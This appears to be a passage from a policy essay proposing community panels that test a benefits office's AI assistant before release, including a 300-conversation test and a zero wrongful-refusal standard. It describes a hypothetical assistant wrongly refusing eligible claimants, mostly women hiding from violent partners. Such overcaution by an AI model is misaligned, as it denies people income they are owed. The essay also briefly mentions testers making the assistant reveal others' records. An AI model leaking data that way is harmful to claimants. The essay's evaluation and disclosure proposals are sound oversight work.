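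The office puts the panel's rights in the invitation to bid, so every supplier can allow for them in its price. The winner must provide a trial version eight weeks before release and give notice whenever the underlying model changes. A supplier that has bought the model from a larger developer needs a matching promise from that developer. If the supplier doesn't have one, the office could insist on keeping the old version until the panel has tested the new one, or choose another supplier.

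The panel then writes 300 test conversations. In some, the claimant is sleeping on a friend's sofa, and in others she has left a violent husband and won't give her address. The lawyer establishes who is entitled to the benefit, and the other members judge whether a person in that position could follow the advice. The panel sets the pass mark at no wrongful refusals. An assistant that wrongly refused 1 per cent of such claimants would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.99 to the power of 300). A pass is reassuring only if the test conversations resemble real ones.

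Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 12 of the 300, and nine of them are women hiding from a violent partner. The supplier has two weeks to answer each finding. The panel can delay release by 30 days, and if it and the supplier still disagree, an outside reviewer decides. In the meantime, the office could let people who have all their documents use the assistant and send everyone else to its staff. Most users would get the faster service, and nobody would lose three months' income because of a known fault.

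After release, every refusal comes with a way to reach a person who can overturn it. If a complaint reveals a mistake, the office searches its records for other people the assistant refused for the same reason and pays them what they are owed. The complaint also becomes another test that the supplier must run before each update.

### Would it slow developers down too much?

A developer that waits a month for a community panel's tests while its rivals carry on may lose customers, and affected people may end up with a less careful company's product. This is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises. The problem is smaller when a buyer imposes the same wait on every bidder, or a regulator imposes it on every company in the market. Panels can also shorten the wait by writing their tests while engineers are still building the system.

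Even so, nobody could convene a panel for every product. BSR reports that generative AI developers release products and updates too quickly to consult thoroughly on each, and that a single system can affect more groups than a company has the resources to meet. It recommends a standing advisory group for general questions, short consultations on particular issues, and close work with affected people on the riskiest products. This is a sensible way to ration effort, but BSR's advisers only advise, so a panel for a high-risk product would also need the powers to test, publish and delay. For routine updates, a supplier could rerun the existing tests and call the panel back only if one failed or the office wanted to use the assistant for a new purpose.

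### Secrets, unpaid work and the loudest voices

Claimants need to use the assistant, but they don't need a copy of the model or its code. Cordes and colleagues suggest a secure room where participants can read the few internal documents that matter, such as the supplier's instructions to the model, without taking anything away. Protecting security is a stronger reason for secrecy than avoiding embarrassment. If the panel found a way to make the assistant reveal other people's records, publishing the method immediately would put claimants at risk, so an outside reviewer could first give the supplier a short period to fix the problem.

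The work is a burden. BSR says civil society groups often feel they are providing free consulting, and the best-known ones receive more requests than they can handle. Some refuse company money because it would compromise their independence, which is another reason to pay through a trustee. Paying 12 people $200 a day for ten days would cost $24,000, a fifth of what the old assistant's mistake cost the 50 claimants. The office would have to make sure these fees didn't reduce anyone's benefits. Cordes and colleagues also warn against paying too much, because representatives might then care more about keeping the job than about the people they represent.

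BSR also finds that company staff often don't know how to draw out and use what people know from experience, and that companies may see a lack of technical knowledge as a barrier. The benefits panel would need someone who could turn "it kept asking for my address" into a change an engineer could make.

Organised groups will tend to dominate any panel, because they are easier to find and more used to meetings. Cordes and colleagues want affected people to choose their own representatives, who should regularly report back to them. That is realistic in a village but much less so for 50 strangers. The panel should therefore have limited powers. It can delay a release over a severe harm and demand reasons, but its approval should not count as the consent of anyone who isn't on it. A claimant who disagrees with the panel must still be able to complain.

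### Shouldn't elected governments decide?

Legislators should decide some questions, such as whether the law requires proof of address, and a panel of 12 unelected people should not overrule them. But legislators probably never voted on how a chatbot should treat a woman who is hiding from her husband. A panel that stops the chatbot from refusing people who qualify is helping to carry out the law. Legislators can also set up the panel themselves and keep the final decision, as Oakland's council did with surveillance technology.

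The objection is weaker for people in other countries. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) points out that institutions in richer countries dominate the debate about governing AI, while people elsewhere suffer the worst harm from its military use. It proposes giving the communities most harmed by military AI a veto over it. A government at war is very unlikely to grant a veto to people in the places it is attacking. For commercial AI, a right to complain in the developer's home country is more realistic. The Eritrean workers who sued Nevsun had no vote in Canada, but the Canadian courts let their case go ahead.
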